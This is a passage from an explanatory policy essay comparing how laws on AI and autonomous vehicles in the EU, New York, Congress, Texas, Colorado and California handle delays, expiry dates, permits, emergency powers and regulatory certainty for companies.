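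The amendment loosened the act but also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Both bans began on December 2, 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Authorities in the member states gained their enforcement powers on August 2, as originally planned, though each country has to set up its authority before it can use them.

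Europe and Colorado both delayed their duties, but Europe kept its duties while Colorado dropped many. If the 2027 date holds, Europe's delay will have reduced people's protection much less than Colorado's rewrite.

### What happens when a law expires

New York's law on testing autonomous vehicles has an expiry date. Legislators passed it in 2017 as a one-year experiment and have extended it several times. The state's traffic law otherwise requires drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, so even tests with a trained specialist in the driver's seat depend on the testing law's exemption. Waymo received its first permit for such tests in New York City in 2025.

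Governor Kathy Hochul tried to go further in January 2026 with a budget proposal that would have let companies apply to run pilot services outside New York City with no human operator in the car, according to Bloomberg's *New York’s Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026). She withdrew it on February 19. Kachwala (2026), in *New York Governor Hochul Pulls Robotaxi Expansion Proposal*, quotes her spokesperson as saying, "It was clear that the support was not there." The Chamber of Progress, a lobby group that Google helps fund, said New Yorkers deserved the same safety benefits as people in Arizona, California and Texas.

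An executive order would not have made the plan possible. Ducey could invite driverless cars into Arizona because nothing in state law prevented it. A governor of New York cannot suspend the traffic law outside a declared disaster, and that law's hand-on-the-wheel rule is a clear obstacle to driverless cars.

The expiry date also means that supporters of testing in New York must win a majority for each extension, whereas opponents of a permanent law would have to win one to repeal it. The need for extensions gives unions and other critics a regular chance to bargain. Temporary permission is a defensible way to run an experiment on public roads but a poor basis for building a depot, so companies have reason to treat New York as a place to gather data and lobby rather than to invest.

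Congress renews its main transport law on the same principle, and Wilson (2026) notes in *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer* that no Congress has ever done so on time. The current law was due to expire on September 30, 2026. With no replacement ready, the Senate voted 90–6 and the House 370–48 to extend it to December 11, according to *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026), an update from APTA, the public transport lobby. The extension left out some guaranteed funding, which cut federal spending on public transport by 20%.

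That deadline was supposed to help the AV bills. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called it "a time limit we're trying to meet" in February. Congress can attach a smaller bill that would not pass alone to one that must pass, which is how it codified parts of two AI orders. But when Congress extends the old law for ten weeks instead, everything legislators hoped to attach has to wait.

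The effect of an expiry date depends on what expires. If New York's legislators do nothing, testing loses its legal basis. If Colorado's do nothing, in 2030 companies lose their guaranteed 60 days to fix violations, and enforcement becomes stricter without a vote. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft in Congress, from Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte, that would block state AI laws for three years. States would regain their powers in the fourth year unless Congress acted. Companies might see that as an abrupt loss of protection, while a legislator who distrusts preemption might vote for the draft only because it expires. Congress's record on deadlines suggests that it would respond to many such expiry dates with short extensions.

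### Two statutes designed to adapt: Texas and California

Legislators can also write a law that can change without further legislation. Texas needs this more than most states because its legislature normally meets for less than five months every two years. If a problem appears in June of an odd-numbered year, the legislature can't act on it until the next regular session, about eighteen months later, unless the governor calls a special one.

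A 2017 Texas law allowed driverless cars and stopped cities from regulating them. In 2025 the legislature added a permit system. Since late May 2026, a company that carries passengers or goods in vehicles without a human driver has needed an authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. The company must state, among other things, that its vehicles are insured, can obey traffic law and can reach a safe state if the system fails. It must also give emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicles.

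The application is mostly a set of promises, as in Arizona, and the department does not give each vehicle a driving test. The act's main advance is that the department can later suspend, revoke or restrict the authorisation if it finds that the vehicles endanger the public, so it can keep a company off certain roads without closing it down. The department can also write and amend its own rules between legislative sessions.

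The permit requirement began about eleven months after Governor Greg Abbott signed the act, compared with 721 days for California's first testing rules, partly because a self-certified application is quicker to design than a real review. In March 2026, before the requirement began, a Waymo car in Houston tried to go the wrong way on a carpool lane, and in April another drove into floodwater, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Because companies did not yet need an authorisation, the state had none to restrict.

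California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 deals with a much less settled technology. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden used in his 2023 order, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as losing control of a model in a way that injures someone, to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The act protects employees who raise concerns, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

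Legislators introduced the bill in January 2025, and its duties began on January 1, 2026, which is fast for a statute. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bigger bill in September 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The act that passed has no such requirement and creates no licence that an official could suspend. An official who received a 24-hour report of a dangerous model could warn people and alert other agencies, but the act provides no way to take the model offline.

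The act allows only weakly for changes in technology. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend updates to the act's definitions every year, including the computing threshold, but only legislators can adopt them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the act's duties will not apply to those models until a new law passes. Biden's order let an agency replace the threshold directly, and a statute could do the same within set limits.

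Delegation also causes delays, as with NHTSA's unfinished AV rules. Colorado's attorney general has until January 1, 2027 to explain what the new notices must contain, and companies must start sending them on that date.

Emergency powers are the ones most worth writing into law in advance, since an agency has no time to ask for them after a crash. But an agency can suspend a permit only if one exists, and legislators have been reluctant to create permits for AI models.

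### How much certainty do statutes give companies?

Companies usually ask for a statute because they want to know the rules before they invest. Jeff Farrah, who runs the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, said in February 2026 that the SELF DRIVE Act would provide "the regulatory certainty needed to scale deployment nationwide". Fong's office made the same case for trucks, which cross state lines and face different rules in each state. The basic logic is sound, since it is harder to get two chambers and a governor or president to change the rules than one official.

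Late changes to these laws did the most harm to companies that had prepared to comply, and little to those that had ignored the law. A business that had finished preparing for Colorado's act in the spring of 2026 learned 47 days before the start date that most of the work was unnecessary. In Europe, the final text of the change appeared nine days before the deadline.

Statutes did give companies warning. Polis asked for changes to Colorado's law on the day he signed it, and every later step there involved a public bill or a court filing. The European proposal was public for eight months. By comparison, Anthropic had almost no time to adjust to the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026. A company can plan around a law that legislators are rewriting in public, even if it can't be sure of the result.

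Laws that permit something also seem steadier than laws that require something. Arizona's 2021 statute has kept its basic terms under a governor from the other party, and Texas waited eight years before adding a permit requirement to its 2017 law. Colorado and the European Union changed costly duties before those duties took effect. Foster's model would predict this pattern, but four laws are too few to prove it. California's frontier AI act is a partial exception, since its duties started on time but were fairly light for the biggest developers, several of which already published safety plans.

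Much of the certainty carmakers want is about who regulates them. Honda supports "a single national standard" over a patchwork of state rules, Legis1 reports. The SELF DRIVE Act could settle who regulates a company on the day it filed its safety case, but the standard would still depend on NHTSA finishing a rule. If NHTSA ran late, states could no longer interfere with the manufacturer, and pedestrians would lose state protection before federal protection existed.
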